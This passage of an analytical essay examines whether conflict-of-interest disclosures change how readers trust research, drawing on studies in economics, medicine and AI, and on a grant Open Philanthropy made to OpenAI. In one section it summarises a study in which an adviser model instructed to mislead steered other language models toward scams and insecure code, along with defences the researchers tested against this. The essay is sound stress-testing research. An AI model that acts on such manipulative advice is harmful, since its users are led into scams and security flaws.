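| Author was seeking a seat on a company board | 42% | 47% |
| Consulting fee from an interested firm | 40% | 41% |
| Expert witness for a private company, paid $400,000 | 36% | 37% |
| Research grant from an interested firm | 34% | 35% |
| Company supplied private data | 20% | 24% |
| Author's earlier book supports the finding | 12% | 13% |

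Most of these discounts are below the overall average of 39%. This is partly because any one type of conflict is much rarer than conflicts in general, so the formula adds less to the fall in trust.

The overall discount is sensitive to *λ*. At a second journal, the *RAND Journal of Economics*, Barrios and colleagues found potential conflicts in 29% of papers, which would make the discount 35%. Chicago Booth's *Scholars’ Conflicts of Interest Matter*, a summary of the same research, gives 65% for the *American Economic Review*, using a broad definition and a shorter period, which would make the discount 53%. Strictly, *λ* should be the share of papers with conflicts that readers *expect*, which the survey didn't measure.

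Stucke and Bentley also question how anyone could estimate this share. One of the studies that Barrios and colleagues use counts 60% of papers as conflicted because of their authors' links to central banks. But a bank may hire economists who already believed in its policies, and the views of a determined minority can spread to colleagues with no such link. Stucke and Bentley worry more that unconflicted authors build on conflicted work and inherit its bias. Readers of the later work see no disclosure, so they don't discount it. The same could happen if an independent commentator repeated an AI company's account of its own unpublished tests.

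Barrios and colleagues define a paper's value as the reader's belief after reading it divided by their belief before, so a paper that changes nobody's mind has a value of one, not zero. A 39% discount in value can therefore mean a larger loss of persuasive power. Suppose readers think a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and an unconflicted paper raises this to 87%. With a 39% discount, a conflicted paper would raise it to 53%. The increase would be 23 percentage points instead of 57, or about 60% smaller.

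Readers may also doubt that authors declare everything. When asked whether colleagues generally disclose their conflicts adequately, only 2% of the economists answered "yes" and another 43% said "mostly", but 78% said "yes" about their own past disclosures. If readers don't take silence as a sign that an author has no conflict, they trust authors who declare a conflict less than those who hide one, who keep the average level of trust. Barrios and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that some authors had withheld their conflicts for this reason. Researchers with nothing to declare also lose trust, because readers suspect them of hiding a conflict.

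### Whether the discount makes readers more accurate

These results do not show that disclosure brought readers' beliefs closer to the truth. The scenarios had no right answers, so Barrios and colleagues could measure whether trust changed but not whether the change was justified.

The researchers compared one result with an outside benchmark. Using published research on central banks' bond-buying programmes, they calculated that a rational reader should cut their trust by 16% on learning that the authors worked for a central bank. The nearest scenario in the survey, the expert witness for the Department of Justice, produced an average fall of 14.5%. But they counted the whole difference between central bankers' and academics' findings as bias, and the calculation doesn't show whether 52% is the right response to a company's control over publication.

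The earlier formula for the reliability of a conflicted finding can at least show how much depends on the true size of the bias. The next table uses the same illustrative inputs and assumes that "trust" means the probability that a finding is true, and that readers respond correctly to papers without a conflict.

| Bias | Belief before disclosure | Belief after a 28% cut | Belief the finding deserves | Effect of disclosure on accuracy |
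|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% | 60% | 78% | Harmful |
| 0.1 | 81% | 58% | 71% | None overall |
| 0.3 | 73% | 53% | 52% | Nearly all the possible gain |
| 0.6 | 68% | 49% | 39% | Most of the possible gain |

The same fall in trust is almost exactly right if conflicted researchers misreport 30% of their negative results, but does more harm than good if they misreport 5%. Barrios and colleagues recommend that promotion committees, courts and literature reviewers discount conflicted papers, and offer their estimates as a first benchmark. But those estimates measure readers' opinions, so adopting them makes sense only if readers are already roughly right.

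A better test would use findings that other researchers had since confirmed or refuted, including work by authors with and without conflicts of interest. All the readers would predict which findings had held up, but only half would see the declarations of interest. Disclosure would have helped if that half predicted more accurately. The experiments with jars of coins came closer to this test because each jar had a known value, but disclosure changed the advice as well as people's response to it.

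### Physicians, reviewers and editors

Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in how often economists cited conflicted and unconflicted papers in the two journals. The distrust reported in the survey may seldom affect how economists use research. But good editors may also have removed the worst effects of the conflicts before publication, and economists also cite papers they don't believe.

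The best-known trial on professional readers found that disclosure had a clear effect. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues had 269 internists read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. Each trial had high, medium or low rigour, based on features such as size, blinding and dropout rate. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), participants knew that the trials were fictional and that the study concerned funding disclosures.

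The internists could tell strong trials from weak ones. But when a summary named a drug company as the funder, they rated the trial as less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug. Barrios and colleagues report that the internists were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after one funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Part of that gap may reflect extra trust in the NIH, since NEJM Clinician notes that NIH funding inspired the most confidence of the three types of disclosure.

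Kesselheim and colleagues found that company funding had this effect whatever the trial's quality, which worried them. They thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour (quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). A large, blinded trial gives a sponsor less room to influence the result than a small, open one, so a careful reader would usually discount it less. But even when a trial is rigorous, the company may have left out an unfavourable outcome or never published a second trial, and a reader can't tell this from a summary.

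A French trial, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014), found no such effect. Each of 354 general practitioners read a summary of one of 75 real company-funded drug trials, all with favourable conclusions. A third of the doctors saw no mention of funding or conflicts, a third saw the name of the company that funded the trial, and a third saw both the company's name and which authors had financial ties to it. The doctors didn't know that the summaries came in different versions.

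Compared with doctors who saw neither the funder nor the authors' ties, those who saw only the funder rated their confidence in the conclusion 0.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and those who saw both rated it 0.4 points lower. Either difference could be due to chance. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues had planned the trial to detect only a large effect, and the results are compatible with a fall of as much as 1.3 points when doctors saw both.

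*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports a randomised study in which Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Naming the industry funder didn't change how credible or clinically relevant they found the results either, even though they were critical of drug companies. They did read more critically when the outcome was positive. Psychiatrists who received drug-company funding or visits from sales representatives found the trial more credible, which resembles the economists' leniency towards their own field.

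*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test under working conditions, run at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 2014 and 2018. The researchers randomly assigned 838 reviewers, who assessed 1,480 manuscripts, either to see the authors' full conflict-of-interest declarations or not to see them. On a five-point scale of overall quality, reviewers gave an average of 2.74 with the declarations and 2.70 without. For manuscripts whose authors had a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. Reviewers who saw the declarations thus rated these manuscripts slightly higher, not lower, though the difference could be due to chance.

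Reviewers considered conflicts important and believed they could correct for them. When John and colleagues asked them what score they would have given in the other condition, their answers averaged 2.67, against actual scores of 2.69. Michael Callaham, the journal's editor-in-chief and one of the researchers, told Lab Manager that even experienced reviewers usually can't describe a specific way to deal with a conflict once they know about it. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) likewise suggests that the lack of clear guidelines explains the result.

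Editors who choose research for doctors to read seem to respond to disclosure, but less strongly than people in surveys. Barrios and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Leuz and others, who examined more than 17,000 articles from seven medical journals. Articles that disclosed industry ties were 7% to 16.5% less likely to appear in a University of Chicago digest of important research for family physicians. The study was observational, so articles with and without ties may have differed in other ways.

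Barrios and colleagues think this understates the true discount. Better researchers may attract more industry money, which would partly hide any penalty. The digest's editors may also hesitate to leave out a powerful colleague's work because their choices are public. Barrios and colleagues compare the digest's figures with their own 39%. The 28% fall in trust would be a fairer comparison, although it still measures belief rather than the chance of selection.

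### Why professional readers responded so differently

Participants in the two studies with large effects, the economists' survey and Kesselheim's trial, knew that the researchers were interested in conflicts of interest, while the French doctors did not. Some of the distrust in the first two studies may therefore have come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, or from paying more attention to a disclosure they would normally skip.

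The studies also differed in how much other information readers had. Participants in the economists' survey had little more than one sentence about each finding, so they had to take the rest on trust. Reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* had whole manuscripts and could examine the methods. In Yudkowsky's terms, the argument may have screened off the author. John and colleagues also asked about a manuscript's quality, not whether its conclusion was true, and a conflict of interest doesn't make a paper less well written. Reviewers who ignored the declarations were therefore not necessarily making a mistake, although they can't check for results that the authors left out. The difference in information can't explain the Dutch result if the psychiatrists had only a short summary.

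Readers may also have assumed the interest before it was disclosed. Suppose doctors value a company-funded trial 39% less than an independent one, but expect nine in ten drug trials to be company-funded. Applied in reverse, the discount formula implies that learning that a company paid should lower their trust by only 6%. If their average confidence were 5 out of 10, it would fall by 0.3 points, too little for the French trial to detect. Readers who don't respond to a disclosure may therefore either not care about the interest or have already allowed for it.

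Readers who know that an essay's author works for an AI company probably assume that the author has a financial stake, so a disclosure of shares may change little. The same disclosure from a university professor would tell them something new. A company employee would surprise readers more by disclosing that they had given their equity away.

### Language models as readers

People also use language models to read for them. Researchers can test these models on tasks with known right answers, which the trials on physicians, reviewers and economists lacked.

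Barrios and colleagues gave GPT-4o their survey 1,000 times for each version of a disclosure. Its reported trust fell slightly less than the public's and about as much as the economists', except that it fell less for the Alzheimer's drug. They argue that this supports their results because such models often make rational choices in economic tests. Stucke and Bentley doubt that a model is a suitable benchmark, because its answers depend on the quality of the text it learned from. GPT-4o may also have learned what people usually say about conflicts of interest, in which case its agreement with them is not independent evidence.

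*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models act on bad advice, describes an earlier test by Wu and others (2025) of how well models take account of speakers' incentives. The models did this very well in controlled settings but began to do worse with more realistic material, such as online advertising.

Robinson and colleagues gave six recent models 24 tasks, based largely on real scams, viruses and security flaws. A model had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best offer from a list that included a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security problem. A second model, GPT-5, acted as an adviser and was given the right answer, along with instructions either to help or to mislead. The tested models were told that the suggestions came from an outside adviser, but not which instructions it had.

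Without advice, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. Misleading advice cut this by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. When asked, the models could often tell the two apart. On a scale from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they rated the actions recommended by misleading advisers at −0.47 on average and those recommended by helpful advisers at 0.54. They seem to have followed misleading advice because they didn't assess it this way unless a researcher asked them to.

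Robinson and colleagues then tried a warning, rather like a vague disclosure. They told the models that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative and that they should follow it only if they believed it was right. With the warning, the models regained 18.1 of the lost points when the advice was bad, but lost 15.6 points when it was good. If these averages hold, the warning improves results only when more than about 46% of advice is misleading. On the coding tasks, it barely changed how well the models resisted bad advice.

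A more elaborate method did better. Robinson and colleagues had the model choose an action without seeing the advice, and separately rate the action that the adviser recommended. They used the rating, *v*, to update a trust score, *w*, which starts at 0.5:

*P* = (1 + *v*)*w* / [(1 + *v*)*w* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *w*)]

new *w* = *w* + ½|*v*|(*P* − *w*)

*P* is the probability that the adviser is helpful, given the rating. The second line moves the trust score part of the way towards *P*. If the adviser and the model disagree, the system follows the adviser only when *w* is higher than the model's usual success rate without advice.

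This recovered 36.4 points under bad advice and lost 17.2 under good advice, so it gives a net gain when more than about a third of advice is misleading. The loss follows from the rule. In a task with only one decision, a model that usually succeeds 70% of the time will replace its own choice with the adviser's only if it rates the adviser's choice at about 0.9 or higher. Helpful advice was rated 0.54 on average, so the model would ignore much of it.

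These percentages come from only 24 tasks, and the adviser was either entirely helpful or deliberately harmful, unlike an author who owns shares in an AI company and sincerely overstates or understates a danger. The warning also did not mention what the adviser stood to gain, so the experiment is better evidence of how models respond to a general warning than of how they would use a specific declaration of interest.

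## Whether interests predict conclusions in medicine, economics and AI

How much readers should discount a claim from someone with a conflict of interest depends on how much such interests distort claims. Medicine has the best evidence, because companies and independent researchers often test the same treatments. Economists have begun to study their own field in a similar way. In AI, researchers have counted ties to industry, but a count doesn't show whether people with those ties reach different conclusions.

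### Sponsored medical studies

To see whether readers' distrust was justified, Barrios and colleagues collected 53 articles on how industry ties affect the results of medical studies. They searched a medical database by keyword, kept only articles from journals ranked at least as high as the *British Medical Journal*, used GPT-4o for a first sort and checked the rest by hand. They report that industry-sponsored studies are on average 1.4 times more likely than others to find a significant result that favors the sponsor.

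That wording overstates the gap, because their figure of 1.39 is a ratio of odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of independent studies favour a product, their odds are 1, and the odds for sponsored studies are 1.39. In that case, 58% of sponsored studies favour the product, which is only 1.16 times the share of independent studies that do.

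| Type of study | Odds ratio | Sponsored studies favouring the product, if half of independent ones do |
|---|---|---|
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 96% |
| Studies of a drug's cost-effectiveness | 2.09 | 68% |
| Reviews that pool earlier reviews | 1.37 | 58% |
| Randomised trials | 1.26 | 56% |
| All types | 1.39 | 58% |

Barrios and colleagues suggest that randomised trials show the smallest gap because researchers must register a protocol in advance, which leaves them fewer choices later. Few people who argue about AI risk follow a registered protocol, so their arguments are more like the observational studies. But applying the figure of 22.4 to them would be rash, because that estimate is probably imprecise. The pooling method gives precise estimates more weight, and this one hardly moved the average.

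Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies reported that the product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. That corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.74, so the gap is somewhat larger than the one Barrios and colleagues found. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had too little data on harms to say whether sponsorship made a difference.

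They also looked for weaker methods in the sponsored studies and found none. Sponsored studies were as good as others at assigning patients to treatments at random, and more of them had satisfactory blinding. A reader who graded every study with a standard checklist would therefore have missed the bias. Kesselheim and colleagues thought that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour, but these results suggest that readers can learn something from the funder's identity that they can't learn from visible rigour. The conclusions of sponsored studies did match their own results less often, a warning sign that readers could find in the papers themselves.

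A high success rate is not enough to show bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials, of which 89% favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 92% when industry was the only funder and 80% when it shared the cost. But trials of successful drugs may attract more citations, and companies may pay for trials only when they already have good reason to think a drug works. They may also test it against a weak drug.

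### The same drugs with different funders

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with this problem by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. The trials covered 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. All were randomised and double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which drug.

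Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, as its average advantage over the other treatments rose from 0.35 to 0.52 standard deviations. Its chance of being the most effective drug in the trial rose from 39% to 67%. Oostrom also confirmed that companies tend to test better drugs and pick worse ones for comparison, so simply comparing sponsored and independent trials mixes the effects of these choices with the effect of sponsorship.

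Most of the effect came from which trials were published, and it shrank considerably when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs were similar in length, dose and the kinds of patients enrolled, although sponsors could have made other choices that the data don't capture.

Honest trials can produce a slanted literature. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and the maker of one runs ten trials comparing them. By chance, its drug comes out ahead in five. If the company publishes all five wins and one of the five losses, 83% of its published trials favour its drug, yet a reader who checks each paper will find no error. If the company declared that it paid for the trials, readers would know to be cautious, but they wouldn't know that four trials were missing.

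An AI company that published only its reassuring safety tests could mislead outsiders in the same way, and so could an advocacy group that collected only examples of AI systems behaving badly.

Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect when comparing only trials that drug companies had funded. This makes sense because a rival company's trial is biased toward its own drug. Likewise, the difference between an AI company's account of its model and a competitor's account includes both companies' biases.

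Sponsorship does not always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled the results of animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger effects in the independent ones. One possible reason is that companies use such experiments to decide whether to pay for trials in people, so an exaggerated result could cost them money (Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage trial at $35 million). But 18 of the 19 animal studies with some industry money concluded in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of the 28 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the sponsors' interest affected how researchers described their results more than the results themselves.

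### Central bankers on their own policies

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought large quantities of bonds to stimulate their economies, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). Their own economists wrote much of the research on whether it worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared that research with academics' work, using 54 studies of QE's effects on output or inflation in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

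Central bank papers found QE more effective than academic papers did. Every central bank paper that reported on statistical significance found a significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers. Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their abstracts. The gap in estimated effects was similar when Fabo and colleagues looked only at published papers, and it remained when they accounted for the type of economic model used.

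They then followed the central bankers' careers. Reporting an effect on output one standard deviation larger was associated with a later career improvement of about half a rank, such as half the step from Economist to Senior Economist. A survey of research heads at 24 central banks showed how managers might influence findings. Managers always reviewed papers before release at 38% of the banks and often did at another 21%. At a third of the banks, the board at least sometimes had to approve a paper.

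The most suggestive evidence comes from Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders were critical of QE. Papers with Bundesbank authors found QE less effective at raising output than academic papers did. If central banks simply attracted people who believe in intervention, or gave them better information about QE, Bundesbank economists should lean the same way as other central bankers. But the result is statistically weak, and the Bundesbank may attract economists who are already sceptical of such policies.

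Fabo and colleagues acknowledge that people who believe in policy may choose to work at policy institutions while sceptics become academics. They had no direct evidence for this, or for two of the incentives they proposed: fear that managers would block a paper and concern for the bank's reputation. The career results don't settle whether self-selection or incentives explain the findings, because a bank that promotes optimists will have more optimistic senior economists over time even if nobody changes a finding to please a manager.

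Academics also have a reason to exaggerate effects, because journals prefer papers with strong results. If the academics did so here, the gap between the two groups would understate the central bankers' bias.

### A dispute between interested parties

Weale and Wieladek (2022), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, pointed out that the size of the gap depends heavily on a few very large estimates. Their summary of the data shows how much these estimates matter. The figures are peak effects, in percent, of a QE programme worth 1% of a country's annual output.

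| Effect on | Central bank mean | Academic mean | Central bank median | Academic median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Prices | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

For output, the means differ by 0.17 points, but the medians differ by only 0.08. When Weale and Wieladek used statistical methods that give extreme values less influence, the estimated differences fell by more than half, and they could no longer rule out that the two groups reported the same effects. When they kept the original method and removed only the most extreme values, the differences shrank but most remained statistically significant. They also confirmed that central bankers used more positive language.

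Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) defended the large estimates in a reply also titled *Fifty shades of QE*. They argued that someone studying earthquakes would be foolish to play down the big ones. Most of the papers with these estimates had appeared in respectable journals, two had hundreds of citations, and central bankers had cited several in speeches. Fabo and colleagues also compared the groups at points across the range of estimates. Central bankers reported larger effects at every point, and the gap in the total effect on output was 0.77 percentage points near the bottom of the range and 1.87 near the top. Most of the differences were not statistically significant on their own.

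The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether working for a central bank changes the typical economist's findings. An estimate's influence is no reason to give it extra weight there, because a widely cited estimate can still be wrong. The other is how far the research that reaches politicians and journalists leans towards QE, and influence matters more for that question. With only 54 papers, neither side can measure the effect on the typical economist very precisely.

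Both sides also have an interest. Weale and Wieladek disclosed that the sample included a paper they published while working at the Bank of England, along with two others that Wieladek co-wrote. Fabo and colleagues include employees of the European Central Bank and the National Bank of Slovakia, and one sits on the Slovak bank's board. Their main finding is unflattering to central banks, so their affiliations don't obviously explain it. More usefully, they published their data, so Weale and Wieladek could test the finding without guessing at anyone's motives.

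There is less evidence on other topics in economics. Barrios and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Asatryan and others on the fiscal multiplier, which is how much a country's output rises for each extra unit of government spending. Estimates of the multiplier were 33% larger in government-funded research than in other research. Governments that want to spend more would welcome that result, but they may also fund economists who already believe in large multipliers.

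Barrios and colleagues also describe a 2013 study in which Luigi Zingales, one of their co-authors, examined the views of a panel of leading economists on executive pay. Economists who had served on a company's board were four times as likely as the others to disagree that the typical chief executive is paid more than they add to the firm's value. Serving on a board might have taught them what executives contribute, or the fees and the time spent with executives might have made them sympathetic. But companies also choose their directors, and are probably less likely to appoint economists who think executives are overpaid.

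### What disclosure rules changed

If disclosure restrained authors, research by authors with conflicts of interest should have become less slanted once journals required disclosure. Medicine offers a rough test, because about 90% of high-impact medical journals had a disclosure policy for authors by 2006. Oostrom found that the effect of sponsorship on psychiatric drug trials fell after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

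Disclosure policies were spreading at around the same time, so the fall could be due to registration, disclosure or a general improvement in standards. Registration probably contributed more. Trials in the US government's public registry had a smaller sponsorship effect than unregistered ones, and most of the effect came from missing trials, which a registry reveals but a declaration of funding does not.

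In economics, the *American Economic Review* has had one of the profession's most thorough disclosure policies since 2012, while the *RAND Journal of Economics* states that it does not consider conflicts when deciding what to publish. Barrios and colleagues found no clear citation penalty for conflicted papers at either journal, so readers' use of research doesn't seem to depend much on the policy. This is a weak test because it covers only papers from 2019 to 2023, long after the *Review* adopted its rule, and measures how often economists cite a paper, not whether its findings are accurate. Comparing the *Review*'s papers from before and after 2012 with those of journals that adopted a rule later would better test whether disclosure makes economists' findings more accurate.

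The most common potential conflict in the *Review*, found in 21% of papers, was reliance on data that its owner could choose to withhold. Barrios and colleagues quote leaked messages from the ride-sharing company Uber about an academic who had finished a commissioned study and asked for data to do an unpaid, independent one. Some executives worried about losing editorial control, but a senior colleague saw "low risk", partly because Uber would decide which data to share. The academic could have accurately declared receiving no payment for the second study, but that declaration would have left out Uber's main source of influence, its control over the data.

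### Industry ties in AI research

AI researchers depend on companies for data and computing power too. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) counted ties to companies in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They examined 58,687 papers from conferences and journals linked to the Association for Computational Linguistics, and classified authors' employers as industry or non-industry by searching for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd".

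At least one author worked for a company in 28% of the papers. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024. It was highest at EMNLP, one of the field's most prestigious conferences, where it averaged 35% over the whole period. At workshops it was 18%. About 3% of all the papers had only industry authors, so most papers with a company author were collaborations between companies and universities.

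Longer author lists could explain part of the rise. If one author in ten works for a company and authors team up at random, 19% of two-author papers and 34% of four-author papers will include someone from industry. Bosten and Kleinberg's figures therefore show how many papers have an industry tie, but not what share of researchers work for companies.

The count also misses many ties. It treats a professor as independent even if a company funds the laboratory, pays consulting fees or has given the professor shares. Readers can already see the ties it does find, because authors print their employer's name on the paper. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the association does not require a conflict-of-interest statement, although many academic journals require one from the same authors. This fits Hagendorff and Meding's earlier finding that only three of more than 10,000 machine learning papers had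 an explicit statement. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a simple statement or checkbox to the submission form.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked for less visible ties by searching the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from any of 14 large technology companies. They reported that 52% of the professors whose funding they could determine had received a grant or award from at least one of these companies. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, the figure was 58%, rising to 97% when support during graduate study and past jobs, including internships, were counted.

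These percentages leave out the many professors whose funding was unknown. The next table shows how low or high each share could be among all professors, depending on how the unknown cases were funded.

| Professors and type of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Possible share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 29% to 73% |
| AI ethics, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 39% to 71% |
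| AI ethics, any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 65% to 98% |

The published percentages are probably too high. Professors with industry funding were easier to classify, because a single mention of a Google award was enough for a "yes", while a "no" required a CV detailed enough to show there were no such awards. The universities were also among the richest and best connected. An internship years ago counted the same as a large current grant. Even so, at least 65% of the AI ethics researchers had some financial tie, which makes it hard to find a comparison group without one.

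Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, whose funding of research became notorious, though they admit the analogy is polarising and imperfect. They don't claim that technology companies intend to influence academics, and they didn't test whether professors with funding reach different conclusions from those without it. They also point out that Google itself had used funding as a reason to question critical research, because Oracle, a company in dispute with Google, helped fund the group that produced it.

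### Selection, knowledge and incentive

Suppose that a survey found that employees of AI companies think a catastrophe is less likely than academics do. The employees' salaries and shares might have influenced their views. But people might also take jobs that fit what they already believe, or employees might know things that academics don't.

Selection alone can produce a large gap between risk estimates inside and outside AI companies, even if nobody changes their mind or responds to an incentive. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, half put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and half at 2%. If 10% of the worried half and 30% of the other half join AI companies, the companies end up with 50 worried employees and 150 unworried ones. The average estimate is then 6.5% inside the companies and 12.1% among the remaining researchers.

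If the worried researchers are the ones who prefer to join, perhaps because the companies offer jobs in safety, the gap reverses, and the average is 15.5% inside the companies and 9.9% outside. Carlsmith is one example, since he was already worried about AI when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. His new equity can't explain a belief he already held, although it could affect how that belief changes later.

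Employees may also have seen unpublished tests that justify more or less concern than outsiders feel. If so, readers who discount employees' views because those employees own shares would be losing some of the best evidence available.

How a reader should respond depends on which explanation is right. If the gap comes from selection, an employee's shares are no reason to discount that employee's argument, but agreement among employees is weaker evidence than it seems. In the first example, three-quarters of the companies' staff are unworried, but only half of the field is. If the gap comes from knowledge, readers should move towards the employees' view. They should discount what each employee says, in the way described earlier, only if the gap comes from incentives.

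Funders can also slant a body of published work by choosing which researchers to support, even if no individual researcher is biased. Abdalla and Abdalla recount how tobacco companies' lawyers looked for academics whose research already suited the industry, including work on whether keeping pet birds caused lung disease, and then paid for more of it. Those scientists may all have been sincere, but the public still got a distorted picture because sympathetic researchers had more money and a larger audience. The same could happen if a technology company funded only critics of AI regulation, or if a charity worried about extinction funded only researchers who shared its concern.

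Surveys also have a selection problem, because they include only people who reply. If half of AI researchers are worried about catastrophe, and 20% of the worried ones answer a survey compared with 10% of the rest, two-thirds of the respondents will be worried. An organisation known for its concern about AI risk could get this result without asking leading questions, if people who share its concern are more willing to reply. It could also get the opposite result if sceptics replied to register their disagreement.

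A survey that found no gap between employees and academics wouldn't prove that employees are unbiased, because company interests can lead them to overstate or understate the danger. If half of the employees overstate it by 5 percentage points and the other half understate it by 5, their errors cancel out in the average.

Researchers could separate the three explanations by collecting data on which they make different predictions.

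| What to compare | If selection explains the gap | If knowledge does | If incentives do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views before people take the job | Already different | Similar | Similar, unless they were hoping for the job |
| The same people before and after joining | No change | Change once they see private evidence | Change once they have a stake |
| Staff with large and small shareholdings but the same access | No difference | No difference | More slant with larger holdings |
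| Staff who can and can't see private test results | No difference | Different views | No difference |
| Answers to questions that events later settle | No consistent advantage | Insiders are more accurate | Insiders err in the direction of their interest |

Bosten and Kleinberg propose comparing what researchers publish before and after they join a company. On its own, this comparison could mislead, because everyone's views may shift as AI improves. A better study would follow people who received job offers from AI companies and compare those who accepted with those who declined.

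Suppose that people who declined a job at an AI company, people who joined without equity and people who joined with it all start with an average risk estimate of 12%. A year later, the averages are 11%, 10% and 7% respectively. The 1-point fall shared by all three groups presumably reflects public events. The further point shared by both groups who joined reflects something about working at the company, such as private evidence or the opinions of new colleagues. The remaining 3 points are associated with equity. But people who refuse equity may differ from those who accept it, so it would be better to compare employees hired shortly before and after a company changed the size of its share grants.

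Even this study would miss people who adjust their views before they apply. An academic who hopes to work for an AI company has an interest that ordinary declarations leave out. Barrios and colleagues cite research by Elisabeth Kempf suggesting that career hopes do little to distort judgement when several employers can observe someone's past work. They warn that the pressure is greater where there are few employers. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Someone who hopes for a grant from one of the few large funders of AI safety work may feel similar pressure in the opposite direction.

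Researchers could borrow Oostrom's method to measure bias in claims about how particular AI systems behave. The developer, a rival company and an evaluator that neither of them pays could run the same safety tests on the same models, after agreeing to publish every result. If the developer still reported its own model as safer than the other two did, the difference could not be due to the choice of model or to unpublished results. With enough models, readers could use the average difference to decide how much to discount what AI companies say about their own products.

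## Disclosures in the AI risk debate, case by case

The evidence from the AI debate itself consists of individual cases, because no one has randomly assigned AI researchers to declare or hide their interests. The same four questions apply to each case. What did the speaker declare, and when? Could a reader tell which conclusion the interest favored, and how strongly? Did the speaker's argument change? Did critics answer the argument or only point to the interest?

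Cases can show how a declaration helps or misleads, but not how often. People remember these cases because a speaker was unusually open or somebody complained, whereas most declarations attract no attention.

### A grant between housemates

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the main benefit Open Philanthropy expected was a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. The document briefly discloses near the end that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

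All of these interests favoured making the grant, but their size was unclear because there is no unit for measuring friendship or family ties. The disclosure still helped a careful reader find a weak point in the argument. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations most worth working with, and that this view rested largely on its technical advisers' opinions. At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI, so a reader who skipped the disclosure would have mistaken their opinions for outside expertise.

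Anyone could assess other parts of the argument, because they didn't depend on who lived with whom. For example, Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, an organisation building it would probably have far more influence than one that only studied its risks.

Nobody can say whether having to disclose changed the argument, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. In a later forum discussion, one commenter said they would have been highly suspicious of the grant if they hadn't trusted Karnofsky. Another replied that nobody's judgement could withstand such a severe conflict of interest in such an influential decision. The second commenter also engaged with the argument itself, and thought the reasoning behind the grant was not unreasonable but the grant's benefits were far from obvious.

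Five months after the grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most disclosures of this kind and removed the bulk of the old ones from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. This is a real drawback of declaring non-financial interests, since declaring a relationship, unlike declaring shares, reveals another person's affairs as well as one's own.

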